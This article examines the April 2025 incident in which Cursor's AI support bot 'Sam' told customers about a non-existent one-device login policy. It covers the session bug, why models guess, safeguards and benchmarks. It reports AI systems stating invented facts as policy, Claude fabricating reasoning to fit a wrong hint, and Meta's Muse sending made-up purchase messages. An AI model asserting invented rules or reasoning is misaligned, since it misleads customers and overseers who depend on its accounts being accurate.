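# The Cursor support bot that invented a one-device login policy, April 2025

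## What happened: the logouts, the false answer and the apology

Cursor is a code editor with built-in artificial intelligence, launched by Anysphere in 2023. In April 2025 a customer emailed Cursor's support to ask why the program kept logging them out. The reply, signed "Sam", attributed the logouts to a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Sam was a bot, and the rule did not exist. Other users read the answer online and believed it, and some cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, one of Anysphere's cofounders, then corrected the answer and apologized publicly.

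Anysphere had a very small staff at the time. *A customer support AI went rogue* (Goldman, 2025), a report in Fortune, put its annual revenue at $100 million and mentioned funding talks at a valuation of nearly $10 billion. Its customers were programmers, many of whom switch between two or three machines in a day.

Sam was a support bot, a large language model that answers customers' questions on a company's behalf. A large language model is a program that learns from a great deal of text and writes by predicting what comes next. It can present a false statement as fact, as fluently as it would a true one. People usually call such a statement a "hallucination", though some writers prefer "confabulation".

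The logouts involved sessions, which are the server's records that a device has logged in to an account. When a developer signs in on a laptop, the server creates a session for that laptop, and the developer does not need to sign in again while the session lasts. If the server deletes the session, the laptop returns to the login screen, even though nothing on the laptop has changed. Cursor's users could see a list of their sessions on their account page. In the forum thread *Multiple Duplicate Sessions in Dashboard After Single Login on Cursor*, a user wrote that each entry was labeled "Desktop App Session" and was due to expire about two months later.

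### From the first logouts to the apology

The logouts started some days before they became news. On Cursor's own forum, in the thread *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, a user with two or three devices complained of constant logouts that had begun "about a week ago". Others reported the same problem between home and office computers, or between Windows and Ubuntu. The thread on duplicate sessions is probably just as early. The forum automatically closes a thread 30 days after the last reply, and the last activity in the duplicate-sessions thread was on 12 May, so users were most likely reporting the fault by about 12 April.

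The most widely read complaint came from a Reddit user called BrokenToasterOven, who worked on a desktop, a laptop and a remote development machine. According to *Cursor AI tech support bot fooled a user*, the Ukrainian technology site dev.ua's retelling of Ars Technica's report, the user found that logging in on one machine immediately ended the session on any other. The user wrote to Cursor's support, and Sam quickly replied that Cursor works with "one device per subscription as a core security feature", as quoted by the technology news outlet eWeek. According to Goldman's report, the email also described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The reply therefore falsely claimed that the rule existed and that Anysphere had caused the logouts on purpose.

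BrokenToasterOven posted about this on r/cursor, the Reddit forum for the program. Goldman wrote on Saturday 19 April that the post had appeared "earlier this week", meaning the week that began on Monday 14 April. Some later lists give a different date. *Incident 1039* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm done by AI systems, dates the incident to 19 April, but that is the day Fortune published its article.

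It isn't certain how many customers got such an email. The quoted sentence comes from one reply to one user, and eWeek and dev.ua describe that one exchange. Goldman wrote of "customers", and a New York Times article excerpted in the AI Incident Database says the bot notified "several customers", but neither gives a number or cites a second email. The number made little difference on Reddit, where readers took the one reply as official confirmation that Anysphere had changed its policy.

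About three hours later, a correction appeared in the Reddit thread. It began, "Hey! We have no such policy." According to the correction, users were free to work on multiple machines, and Sam's email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". Truell almost certainly wrote the correction, since Goldman and eWeek both name him as its author. The dev.ua report attributes it to an unnamed Cursor representative and mentions Truell only afterwards, with the apology, but that description also fits Truell, who is a cofounder.

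The moderators of r/cursor locked the thread and then removed it. By then the story had reached Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, where users also complained about the removal. Truell also replied there, writing that Anysphere had refunded the user and that "any AI responses used for email support are now clearly labeled as such". The company used AI replies as a "first filter" for support email. Truell also gave a technical cause for the logouts and said a fix had been released.

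eWeek wrote that Cursor had refunded "affected users", but in dev.ua's more detailed account, Truell spoke of refunding a single user, the one who had complained. dev.ua's version is the safer one to rely on. Cursor didn't respond to Fortune's request for comment, so the company's side comes almost entirely from what Truell wrote on the two discussion sites.

### The session bug

On Hacker News, Truell attributed the logouts to a race condition, a bug whose outcome depends on the order or timing of events. He wrote that on very slow internet connections, the race created unneeded sessions that displaced the real ones.

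Cursor published no further details, but faults of this type usually start when a program sends a login request, gets no answer within a set time, treats the request as lost and sends another. On a slow connection the first request may only be late, in which case both reach the server. Unless the server can recognize the second as a repeat, it opens a session for each. If the account has a session limit, the extra session can force the server to delete another, commonly the oldest, which may belong to a computer that its owner still wants to use.

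To keep the arithmetic short, this illustrative example assumes a limit of three sessions and a rule of deleting the oldest.

| Step | What happens | Sessions on the server afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The developer logs in on the desktop | Desktop |
| 2 | The laptop, on a slow connection, sends a login request, and the answer is late | Desktop, Laptop A |
| 3 | The laptop sends the request again | Desktop, Laptop A, Laptop B |
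| 4 | The laptop sends it a third time, and the server deletes the oldest session to make room | Laptop A, Laptop B, Laptop C |

The laptop needs only one of its three sessions. The developer returns to the desktop, finds the login screen and signs in. If the desktop is on the same slow connection, it also sends three requests, and its three new sessions push out all three of the laptop's. The laptop then shows the login screen. Only the machine the developer used last works, so the developer cannot tell whether Anysphere has decided to allow only one device per subscription.

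With a good connection, the desktop sends only one request, its new session replaces Laptop A, and both machines keep working as long as the laptop is using one of its other two sessions. A fault of this type would therefore affect some customers with two computers but not others. Later in *Auto logout frequently when use in [Maybe] multiple devices*, one participant did report using Cursor on one machine at work and another at home without ever having the problem.

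The forum also has direct evidence of extra sessions. In *[BUG?] Multiple Active Sessions Created When Logging In* a user on Windows signed in once, saw more than ten new sessions appear on the account page, and found that Cursor had logged out their other device at the same time. Another participant went back from version 0.48.9 to 0.48.7, and the problem stopped. A user in the auto-logout thread also compared the versions and found that 0.48.7 opened one session per login while 0.48.9 opened more than ten, but was unsure about 0.48.8.

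These reports support the more important half of Truell's explanation. There were surplus sessions, and they did push out real ones. There is less evidence for the part about slow connections. No one in these threads mentions a slow connection, and the Windows user called the login "just a standard sign-in". The participants noticed the version number instead. Perhaps the newer version repeated its requests sooner, so that an ordinary connection became slow enough to set off the race. Or perhaps Truell's diagnosis was right for BrokenToasterOven, whose complaint it addressed, but too narrow for the others. The reports don't contain enough information to tell which.

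Truell had given another explanation before the race condition. According to dev.ua, he said Anysphere had changed its servers to make sessions more secure, and the change had unintentionally ended some users' sessions. eWeek attributed the logouts to "a security update". The two explanations can both be true, since the race condition explains how the security change went wrong. For example, if Anysphere had begun to enforce a stricter session limit as a security measure, duplicate sessions that had been accumulating harmlessly would then start to log people out.

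Truell's first explanation concerned the servers, while forum users found that the fault depended on which version of the program they had installed. These findings don't contradict each other, since a change to session handling can easily affect both the servers and the program, but Anysphere never published an account that connected them. According to Goldman, the company was still investigating when Truell gave his first explanation.

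### The suspicion that the rule was real

Some users did not believe the correction and suspected that Anysphere had introduced a one-device rule on purpose, then blamed the bot after seeing the reaction. The removal of the Reddit thread did not calm them.

They had some evidence for their view. In the auto-logout thread, someone replying on Cursor's behalf began by acknowledging that "you can only use Cursor on one machine at a time". Similar advice had appeared before the incident. In the thread *Unable to login*, a user had trouble with version 0.46.8, built on 28 February 2025, and another participant recommended closing the program on one device before opening it on the next. Without any help from Sam, the user concluded that Cursor had a one-device term of service, and asked the company to print it in bold on the payment page.

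Anysphere also had a possible motive for limiting devices. In *Lower the limit to 2 devices per account*, a thread that seems to date from around the end of 2024, a subscriber complained that groups of eight or ten people were sharing one account through a proxy, which made them look like a single user. The subscriber asked the company to clamp down, and a one-device limit would have done that. When the logouts came, one participant in the auto-logout thread defended the supposed policy for this reason.

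The first evidence against the suspicion is how the fault behaved. A company that wants to limit its customers to one device has no reason to open ten sessions for each login, or to log people out of the device they are using. One user reported something close to that second problem. They had two Cursor windows open on the same computer, one for each half of a project, and only one stayed logged in. Surplus sessions explain this, but a device limit doesn't. The fault also disappeared when users went back to an older version, as bugs often do. A subscription rule would more likely be enforced on the company's servers and apply to every version.

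The staff reply that acknowledged the limit of one machine at a time also said that Cursor wanted to support people with several machines. It attributed the logouts to changes with "unintended side effects" and promised a solution within 24 hours. The copy of the thread has no dates, so the reply may have come after the uproar on Reddit, and a determined sceptic could argue that the company was already backing down. The thread about lowering the limit is harder to dismiss because it came well before the uproar. Its participants assumed that Cursor allowed ten devices per account.

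Advice on the forum after the incident was similar. In *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, v-machine asked about the policy on moving between machines. One reply said that two or three devices were fine if the customer used one at a time, but that the system might flag simultaneous use as misuse. In *Can a Cursor subscription be used on two devices simultaneously*, a participant also warned that the system might treat simultaneous use as abuse and log out one of the devices, but added that a paying subscriber was unlikely to run into this without using ten devices at once.

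The suspicion that Cursor had a deliberate one-device rule and hastily disowned it therefore has very little support, but a weaker version has some. Cursor did discourage using one account on two machines at the same time, and people on its forum described this in words that a hurried reader could easily take for a one-device rule. Several participants in the auto-logout thread did take it that way. They were already protesting against "this rule" and "this policy", and none of them mentioned an email from Sam. Truell's correction was true but incomplete. Customers were free to install Cursor on several machines and move between them, but the correction left out the discouragement of simultaneous use, the part of Sam's answer nearest to the truth.

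## Why a support bot can state a rule that nobody made

Anysphere has not disclosed which language model wrote Sam's emails, what instructions it had or which documents it could consult, and no log of the exchange is public. Outsiders therefore can't trace the false answer to a particular fault, though the general causes of such errors are much better known.

### From the customer's email to the reply

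An email support bot usually works in four steps. The customer's message arrives. A search program looks through the company's help pages and policies for passages that resemble the message and passes them to the model, a step called retrieval. The model drafts a reply from the message, the passages and its standing instructions. Software then either sends the draft or holds it for an employee to read. It is unclear from Truell's phrase "first filter" whether an employee read any of Sam's replies before they went out.

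Each step can go wrong when the real cause is a bug that the company hasn't found yet. The customer's message describes only a symptom that a device limit would also produce, so it contains no evidence that the cause is a bug instead.

Retrieval doesn't help with an undiscovered bug, because no help page describes it, but the search program usually returns something anyway. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) used simulated bank customers to test one common set-up, in which each search returns the ten closest documents, even if none is close to the question. For a question about logouts, these would probably be pages on signing in, account security and subscriptions, and most of the words in Sam's answer would come from them. If Sam could also search Cursor's forum, the one-device rule may have been an exaggeration of older advice there against using two machines at once.

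When the model drafts a reply, it has no passage that answers the question. But its training text almost certainly contained many explanations that a software subscription covers a limited number of devices, so it is likely to write a similar one. The draft has the same tone and grammar as a correct reply, and the software won't hold it back unless someone has built a check on the facts.

### A question that expects a reason

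In asking why, the customer assumed that there was a reason and that support knew it. "I don't know" would have been true, but an invented rule had the form of the explanation the customer was asking for.

There is some experimental evidence that a model will supply reasons to fit an expected conclusion. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic gave its model Claude a hard mathematics problem with an incorrect hint about the answer. Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint, producing intermediate steps that would lead to it. A support email is only loosely comparable, because the customer reported a real symptom and didn't suggest a false answer, but there too the model had to find something that would lead to a fixed result.

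In a more recent case, the prompt called for news. *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, drew on more than two dozen internal posts about Muse, an AI agent that Meta launched in September 2026 to run errands for consumers. Employees wrote that Muse had sent them made-up information about purchases, including orders they had never placed. Muse also sent the balances of two bank accounts to an employee who used it to check the weather for fishing and had not discussed banking with it.

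Meta's spokesperson told Reuters that many of these messages were hallucinations and that the company had already dealt with them. According to a member of Meta's Superintelligence team, whose explanation Constantin (2026) relayed in *‘An extreme privacy violation’*, built-in prompts push Muse to contact users between sessions, and it appeared to invent messages in response. If so, the prompts required a message whether or not there was anything to report. Reuters couldn't establish whether the bank balances were invented or belonged to other customers. Meta has an interest in saying they were invented, since showing real balances would be a leak of private data. The same doubt applies to the orders that nobody placed.

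### Why models guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examines the two stages of training to explain why models often don't abstain when they lack an answer, although in principle they could.

In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to produce text like the text in a very large collection. Kalai and colleagues compare this with a simpler task, sorting a mixture of valid statements and random errors, half of each, into the two kinds. They prove that, approximately,

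*rate of errors in what the model writes ≥ 2 × rate of errors in its sorting.*

The full theorem subtracts two more terms. Both are small if there are many more wrong answers than right ones and if the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones on some subject will therefore generate false ones, even if every sentence in its training text was true.

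Sorting true statements from false ones is hardest when the facts follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other facts about them, so a model can learn the date only from its training text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, the model will probably be wrong about at least 20% of birthdays after pretraining. The number of devices a small company allows per subscription is a similar kind of fact. A model that finished training before the logouts began could not have learned about the bug.

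Developers then adjust the model in a second stage, post-training, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests work against this, because they award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose a model has an answer that is 20% likely to be right. If it guesses, its average score is

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.2,

while abstaining earns 0. Under this scoring, any guess with some chance of being right beats abstention. If a wrong answer costs one point, the same guess earns

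0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6,

and the model does better to abstain. More generally, a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) points makes guessing worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above *t*. A company that wanted its support bot to answer only when more than 90% sure would set the penalty at nine points, and the 20% guess would then score −7.

Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit. They prove that guessing is the best strategy on tests like those nine. It is reasonable to infer that real models keep guessing because developers pursue high scores, but the proof doesn't measure how large this effect is. The argument also covers models with retrieval, since the tests still reward a guess when the search finds nothing useful.

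Anthropic's researchers traced the computations of Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that it declines to answer by default. A group of internal connections makes the model respond that it has too little information, unless a "known entity" feature suppresses them. This feature is a pattern of activity that appears when a question concerns something familiar. It became active for a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan, which Claude answered, but stayed inactive for one about Michael Batkin, an unknown name, and Claude declined. When the researchers switched the feature on artificially, Claude answered quite consistently that Batkin plays chess.

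The same misfire can occur without any intervention, when the model recognizes a name but has no other information about the person. freeCodeCamp (2026), a site that teaches programming, applied this to Cursor in an article on hallucination. "Device", "login" and "blocked" are familiar words, so a question containing them might switch off the model's default refusal even though no policy existed. The article acknowledges that this isn't proved. The explanation also assumes that Sam ran on a model that works like Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's examples concern people's names, and its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation.

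### Whether several customers could get the same rule

One model can easily give many customers the same invented answer. If they ask nearly the same question, and the bot has the same instructions and documents each time, the model assigns nearly the same probabilities to the possible replies. Most such software picks words with some randomness, so the replies vary more when many answers are equally plausible. Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and received three different wrong dates. A year has hundreds of plausible birthdays, but a logout has only a few common explanations, including a device limit, so an invented policy is more likely to repeat than an invented date.

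It's unclear whether this happened at Cursor. freeCodeCamp's article says the bot gave the same rule to "multiple users", but neither it nor the earlier news reports reproduce a second email.

### What safeguards would have caught

A company can require its bot to support every statement about policy with a passage from the company's documents, and have a program check the passage before the reply goes out. This would probably have stopped Sam's answer, since there was no one-device policy to cite, but it wouldn't have supplied the true cause of the logouts. The check has to compare meanings, because a model can cite a real page about account security for a rule that the page doesn't contain. The documents also have to be complete. freeCodeCamp's article describes a software company that released a feature in April 2026 without updating its support bot's database. The bot told a paying customer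 that the feature didn't exist and, when the customer objected, that the company was "ripping you off".

If the bot had abstained, the question would have gone to a person. Telling a model to answer only when it is sure isn't enough, as the three birthdays show, so developers have to train it to abstain and test it with questions that have no answer. But a bot that abstains too often is useless. In *Know2Guess* (2026), a test that mixes answerable questions with ones where the model should abstain, the small model Qwen3-8B abstained every time it should have, but also on 36% of the questions it was supposed to answer. Llama-3-8B abstained too rarely, on only 11% of the questions that called for it. Qwen3.5-9B largely avoided both faults, abstaining correctly 92% of the time and needlessly in under 6% of cases, though it gave the right answer to only about half of the answerable questions.

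freeCodeCamp's author also recommends asking the model the same question several times and comparing the meanings of the answers. If they disagree, the model is probably guessing. This would work well for birthdays. But if Sam really did give the same rule to several customers, as the same article has it, its answers would have agreed with each other and passed the test.

A second model can check the first one's draft, but how many errors it catches depends on what it is given. A checker given the company's policies and told to find unsupported claims would probably have flagged the one-device rule. If it had been given only the email exchange and asked whether the reply was reasonable, it might well have approved it, because it would have been trained on text similar to the first model's, in which many subscriptions have device limits.

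Human review seems the surest safeguard. A reviewer could have caught the error without knowing about the bug, by looking for the policy and failing to find it. A reviewer who searched the forum might also have found the earlier complaints about logouts. But a reviewer who doesn't know about the bug may still approve the false answer, because it explains the symptom, sounds official and gives a busy employee no obvious reason to investigate. That risk is serious in Cursor's case, because the staff reply in the forum's auto-logout thread acknowledged a similar limit.

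### How often models still fail

Tests of hallucination have started to use the kind of scoring that Kalai and colleagues recommend. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis, asks factual questions that a model must answer from memory, and scores a wrong answer lower than an abstention. Scores run from −100 to 100, with 0 meaning as many wrong answers as right ones. When the test came out in November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models scored only slightly above 0. In the latest results on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* listing, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

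That is a large improvement in about a year, even allowing for a revision of the test in between, but the models still guess. Fable 5.1 had the highest share of right answers, 68%. If the index is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, as its scale suggests, Fable 5.1 answered about 22% of the questions wrongly and abstained on only about 10%. The questions are deliberately difficult, so the error rate on ordinary support email should be lower.

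The main series of customer service tests began with τ-bench, in which one language model plays a customer and another has to resolve the request under a written company policy, using software tools to change bookings or orders. In the second version, τ²-bench, each task requires the agent either to refuse something the policy forbids or to make the correct change, according to *PolicyGuide* (2026). Leading models routinely pass more than 80% of the airline, retail and telecom tasks, according to *τ-knowledge* (2026), an update from Sierra, which developed the tests.

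Those scores should be read with some caution. *J-tau* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of the test, finds that the original includes tasks that are unsolvable or have no single right outcome, and that it combines scores in a way that overrates some models. An agent can also reach the right outcome while breaking the rules, for example by processing a return before the customer has confirmed it. *CXBench* (2026) therefore scores the procedure separately from the result.

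In these older tests the agent receives the policy at the start. A support bot like Sam usually has to find it, and the τ-Knowledge test by Shi and colleagues is closer to this. Its agents serve the customers of an imaginary bank and have 698 documents to search. There are 97 tasks, which need an average of about 19 documents each. The best model in March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. Even when the researchers gave the agents exactly the documents each task required, the highest score was 39.7%, so better searching alone would not have solved the problem. About 23% of the failures involved inefficient searches or unwarranted assumptions. For example, many agents assumed the customer meant credit cards when asked which account had the best referral bonus.

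Scores have roughly doubled since then. Sierra later reported 37.4% for GPT-5.5, which succeeded on all four attempts at 20.6% of the tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, which runs the banking test independently, now ranks Qwen3.8 Max first, at 51.3%, just ahead of Grok 4.6 and Muse Spark 1.3. The leading model still fails almost half the tasks, though many of these are much longer than a question about logouts. Only two of the 97 tasks in the March version directly checked whether an agent would invent an answer when the documents contained none, so an agent could have failed both and still scored almost 98%.

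## What the false answer cost Cursor, and whether it kept AI in support

Anysphere does not appear to have published a figure for cancelled subscriptions. There is little public evidence, and most of it is from users' posts on Reddit and Hacker News that week.

### The "wave of cancellations"

The user who submitted the story to Hacker News wrote of "dozens" of cancellations, and the headline called them "mass" cancellations until a moderator removed the word "mass". One reader counted only four Reddit users who said they had cancelled or would cancel, and three of them attached a condition. Once Truell corrected the answer, anyone who had threatened to leave if the rule was real no longer had that reason.

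The reader's count is a poor estimate of how many people cancelled. Most people who cancel a subscription don't announce it, and the moderators of r/cursor locked the thread while the story was still spreading. But people who announce that they are leaving sometimes stay. The true number could have been in the dozens, but the only known source for that figure is the person who submitted the story.

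The claim then reached the press. Goldman wrote at the start of the Fortune report that the bot had triggered "a wave of cancellations", but later mentioned only "reports of users cancelling their subscriptions", which is closer to the evidence. The article gives no number and quotes nobody who cancelled because of the rule.

The claim passed from Fortune into the AI Incident Database, whose entry has "Leading to Subscription Cancellations" in its title, though the description below uses the word "reportedly". The entry lists three news reports, but they aren't all independent, since the one from the news site Newser retells the New York Times article. The editors also list unnamed small businesses among those allegedly harmed. A reader who sees the cancellations in both Fortune and the database could easily think that two sources had confirmed them.

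### Why users might have left

Customers who left Cursor that April could have had several reasons. The logouts made the program tiresome to use on two machines, and Sam's answer made the problem look permanent. Some users saw the removal of the Reddit thread as a cover-up, and others had older complaints about slow support and unpaid refunds.

The order of events separates some of these causes. The logouts began several days before the Reddit post, so customers who left before then hadn't read Sam's answer there. The thread disappeared only after Truell's correction, so customers who left over its removal were objecting to how the company handled the matter, and may not have believed the correction.

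The effects of the logouts are much harder to separate from those of the invented rule. BrokenToasterOven experienced both, as did any reader who was already being logged out when they saw the post. Even a customer who left because of the rule may have heard about it on Cursor's forum rather than from Sam.

The one named customer in Fortune's report who stopped using the product had a different complaint. Melanie Warrick, cofounder of the healthcare startup Fight Health Insurance, told Goldman that Cursor's AI agent kept showing an error, and that support didn't fix it but sent the same canned reply several times, which Warrick thought was probably AI-generated. Warrick wrote, "I stopped using it", which could mean either the agent or the whole program. Warrick didn't mention logouts or a device limit.

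Anysphere could answer the question better from its own records. Customers with only one computer had no reason to fear a one-device rule and were less exposed to the logouts, so a jump in their cancellations after the Reddit post would suggest a loss of trust. Cancellations among customers who had several computers and were still on version 0.48.7, which forum users had found free of the fault, would show the effect of the rule without the logouts. The company hasn't published such a comparison.

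### Growth after the incident

Cursor's business grew quickly in the following months. The figures below are annualized revenue, which is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by twelve. The earlier ones come from *Why SpaceX bought Cursor*, by the research company Sacra, and the later ones from *Cursor's crossroads* (Garfinkle, 2026), a Fortune profile of the company.

| Month | Annualized revenue | Source |
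|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | $65 million | Sacra |
| February 2025 | $100 million | Sacra |
| April 2025 | $200 million | Sacra |
| May 2025 | $500 million | Garfinkle |
| October 2025 | $1 billion | Garfinkle |
| February 2026 | $2 billion | Garfinkle |

Investors valued the company at $2.5 billion at the start of 2025. By December its valuation was $29.3 billion and it had more than 300 employees (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*).

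This growth rules out a collapse in subscriptions, but it can't show that the incident cost Cursor nothing. Revenue reflects new customers as well as departing ones, and in the spring of 2025 the new customers would have offset even a large loss. If 10,000 customers paying $20 a month had cancelled, annualized revenue would have fallen by $2.4 million. Between April and May it rose by about $300 million, or roughly $10 million a day if the two figures are a month apart, so about six hours of growth would have made up for the loss. The two figures come from different sources and may not be comparable, but even if the real growth was several times slower, it would be impossible to tell from revenue whether four customers cancelled or several thousand.

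It is also impossible to know how fast Cursor would have grown without the incident. Some programmers may have read about Sam and never tried the product, and a count of cancellations would not include them. Much of the later growth may also have come from large companies, whose purchasing departments have different concerns from an individual developer who uses two laptops. According to Garfinkle, 67% of the Fortune 500 used Cursor by March 2026.

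Some customers left in 2026, but there is little reason to connect this with Sam. Garfinkle reported that one investor had seen several startups move away from Cursor, and that a company called Valon had set off talk on social media that "Cursor is dead". The main competitor was Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which writes and changes code with less supervision. Anthropic could also offer it at prices Cursor couldn't match, because Cursor was paying retail prices for Anthropic's models. Garfinkle doesn't mention customer support among the reasons for leaving.

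In April 2026 SpaceX announced that it had the right to buy Cursor, or to pay $10 billion to work with it instead, according to WTOP's *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). On 14 August, Cursor (2026) announced that SpaceX had completed the purchase that day. The $60 billion price was about twice Cursor's valuation the previous December.

On 30 November SpaceX renamed the program Grok Build, after its own family of AI models. Ehsan (2026), in *The Cursor Name Is Gone. SpaceX Just Renamed It Grok Build*, reported that Anysphere still exists as a subsidiary and that Truell is now a senior vice president at SpaceX's AI division. Cursor brought in $608 million between the deal's closing and 30 September, a rate of about $4.6 billion a year. Its position isn't entirely secure, because it still offers competitors' models. According to Ehsan, OpenAI reportedly planned to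 cut off Cursor's access on 12 November and then granted an open-ended extension.

### AI in Cursor's support since April 2025

Anysphere kept AI in customer support after the incident, though Truell said in April 2025 that the company was building a bigger support team.

At a Fortune conference in December 2025, Truell said that Cursor had automated about 80% of its employee support tickets, which are requests from the company's own staff of the kind an office help desk handles. He also described a system that lets employees ask an AI any question about the company, according to Nolan. Neither concerned customers, so the 80% figure doesn't show how much of customer support Cursor had automated. It also doesn't show how well the AI performed there, because an employee can check a doubtful answer with a colleague, while a customer who wrote to Sam had no easy way to check the company's policy.

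In a later post on its website, Cursor said its technical support staff use several AI subagents, programs that each handle one part of an investigation and run at the same time. One searches the server logs for the point of failure, while another searches internal messages and notes for earlier cases and workarounds. Others write up the evidence for an escalation and draft a customer reply that leaves out internal details. Staff then review the combined output.

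This arrangement would have suited the logout problem much better than a bot that replied from help pages. The logs might have shown ten new sessions after a single login, which would have given a reviewer reason to doubt a one-device rule. The post is also an advertisement, since the support staff use Cursor's own product, and it gives no error rates.

It is less clear who answers billing questions. In the forum thread *How do I contact human support for Cursor?*, a customer wrote in 2026 that a subscription had renewed for a year without being used, and that an "automated AI agent" had refused a refund. The customer claimed to be eligible for the refund and asked for a human agent, "if there are any". A Cursor employee replied on the forum.

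In another thread, *How to get in touch with a human being at cursor?*, a customer complained that Cursor seemed to have no people in support. The customer later wrote that an employee had got in touch and been helpful, but that the billing team had not. So Cursor does have human support staff, though some customers have trouble reaching them. Support forums attract people with unsolved problems, and two complaints can't show how common these experiences are. But if the first customer's account is right, an AI at Cursor could still refuse a refund request in 2026 before the customer had reached a person.

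### The argument over AI on the front line

Anysphere had good reason to let AI answer customers first, because it had a very small staff and its user base was growing faster than it could hire. A bot can answer a hundred emails at once, at any hour, and many of those emails ask about things a help page already explains. Without the bot, some customers would have waited days instead of minutes for an answer, and customers were already complaining about slow support.

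Human agents also make mistakes. A staff member replying in the forum's auto-logout thread came close to stating the same rule as Sam, but also promised a solution. Sam's answer gave the customer no reason to wait for a fix or report a bug.

A comparison between a bot and human staff therefore has to include more than the number of mistakes. If twenty customers write to a small human team about sudden logouts, someone will probably notice the similarity and ask an engineer. A bot that answers each email separately can send the same false explanation twenty times, and some of the customers will accept it and stop writing. The company then loses the complaints that would have led it to the bug. It is unknown whether Cursor lost complaints this way, and users were reporting the problem on its forum anyway.

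The two sides disagree about whether a bot saves more money than its extra false answers cost. Suppose a bot saves $5 on each email and gives one more false answer per hundred emails than human staff would. It saves $500 for every extra false answer, so the company comes out ahead if those answers cost it less than $500 each on average. Most probably do, because the customer writes again and someone corrects the mistake. But a few reach thousands of other customers, as Sam's did, and the average depends heavily on how often that happens and how much it costs each time. A company can't learn this from a few ordinary weeks, and Cursor's public figures don't include the cost of even its own case.

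The outside experts in Fortune's report all urged caution. Sanketh Balakrishna, an engineering manager at the cloud company Datadog, told Goldman that AI alone still struggled with the empathy and problem-solving that support requires. Amiram Shachar, who heads the security company Upwind, warned that an AI without constraints will fill gaps with unsupported information. He also mentioned Klarna, a payments company that had reversed a plan to replace all its human agents, reportedly after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations.

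Amr Awadallah, the head of Vectara, called the Cursor case "exactly the worst-case scenario" slowing the adoption of AI agents. Vectara sells tools that reduce the risk of hallucination, so it has a direct interest in companies taking that risk seriously. The others have a less direct interest. Datadog sells monitoring software, which Cursor's support staff now use to search their logs, and Upwind sells security for cloud systems. Cassie Kozyrkov, who criticized Cursor on LinkedIn, works as an AI adviser. Cursor has an opposing interest because it sells AI tools to businesses.

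Awadallah's description is hard to accept, regardless of what Vectara sells. Sam could send a false email, but it isn't known to have changed anyone's account, and Truell publicly corrected the answer within hours. Goldman's article describes worse possibilities, such as an AI agent sending a wire transfer that the recipient refuses to return. Balakrishna's narrower warning, against relying entirely on a bot, fits the case better. Warrick kept getting the same useless reply, and BrokenToasterOven got a prompt but false one. Both needed someone who could investigate the fault. According to Cursor's later post, its technical staff and their subagents do that work.

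## Whether customers could tell that Sam was a machine, and who answers for what it said

A customer has to know that a reply came from a machine before asking for a person to investigate a fault. Some of Cursor's customers apparently didn't know, but the only evidence is secondhand press accounts and a few users' posts.

### What customers could see

According to Fanatical Futurist's *Another AI bot causes a mess after inventing a company policy* (2025), BrokenToasterOven "did not suspect that Sam was not human". The article appears to retell Ars Technica's report, so it isn't independent evidence.

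One Hacker News commenter reproduced Sam's signature as "Cursor AI Support Assistant". If that is accurate, and if BrokenToasterOven's email had the same signature, Anysphere had at least partly disclosed that Sam was a machine. But the signature could mean either an AI support assistant at Cursor or a human support assistant at "Cursor AI". People often call the product "Cursor AI", so the second reading is an easy one to make, and the first name "Sam" makes it more likely.

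Another user reported asking Sam whether it was human and getting no answer. The software might simply have closed the request, but a company that wanted its customers to know could have set up the bot to answer. Nobody has independently confirmed either user's report. Truell's announcement that AI replies were "now clearly labeled" is firmer evidence, because it implies that any earlier labels had not been clear.

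In a LinkedIn post that Goldman quoted, Cassie Kozyrkov, formerly Google's chief decision scientist, blamed the uproar on Cursor's failure to tell users that Sam was a bot. She wrote that Cursor's leaders should have understood that AI makes mistakes, that it can't take responsibility for them, and that "users hate being tricked by a machine posing as a human". If the signature is genuine, saying that Cursor failed to tell users is a little too strong. Her first two points don't depend on the signature, because a clearly labeled bot could have invented the same rule.

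### What a label would have changed

One objection to labeling AI replies, as Cursor then did, is that a label gives customers a reason to doubt an answer but doesn't give them a correct one. If Sam's email had been clearly labeled, customers still wouldn't have known why they were being logged out. And if a bot answers 95 emails out of 100 correctly, the label casts as much doubt on those 95 as on the five wrong ones, so customers who check every answer lose much of the time the bot was supposed to save them.

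The objection is right about the customer's original question, but a label could still have helped people who read Sam's reply on Reddit. They took Sam's sentence as an official announcement, and more of them might have asked for confirmation before cancelling if they had known that a language model wrote it. The label would have to be copied along with the sentence, though, and a user who quotes one sentence from an email usually leaves out the signature. A label is also much more useful if the email offers a way to reach a person who can find the true answer.

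### Disclosure laws

The EU's AI Act did not yet prohibit unlabeled chatbots in April 2025. The Act is the most obvious basis for a commenter's claim at the time that an unlabeled bot was illegal in the European Union. Article 50 requires providers to design AI systems that interact directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person. The Act became law in August 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date for the chatbot duty, more than 15 months after Sam's email.

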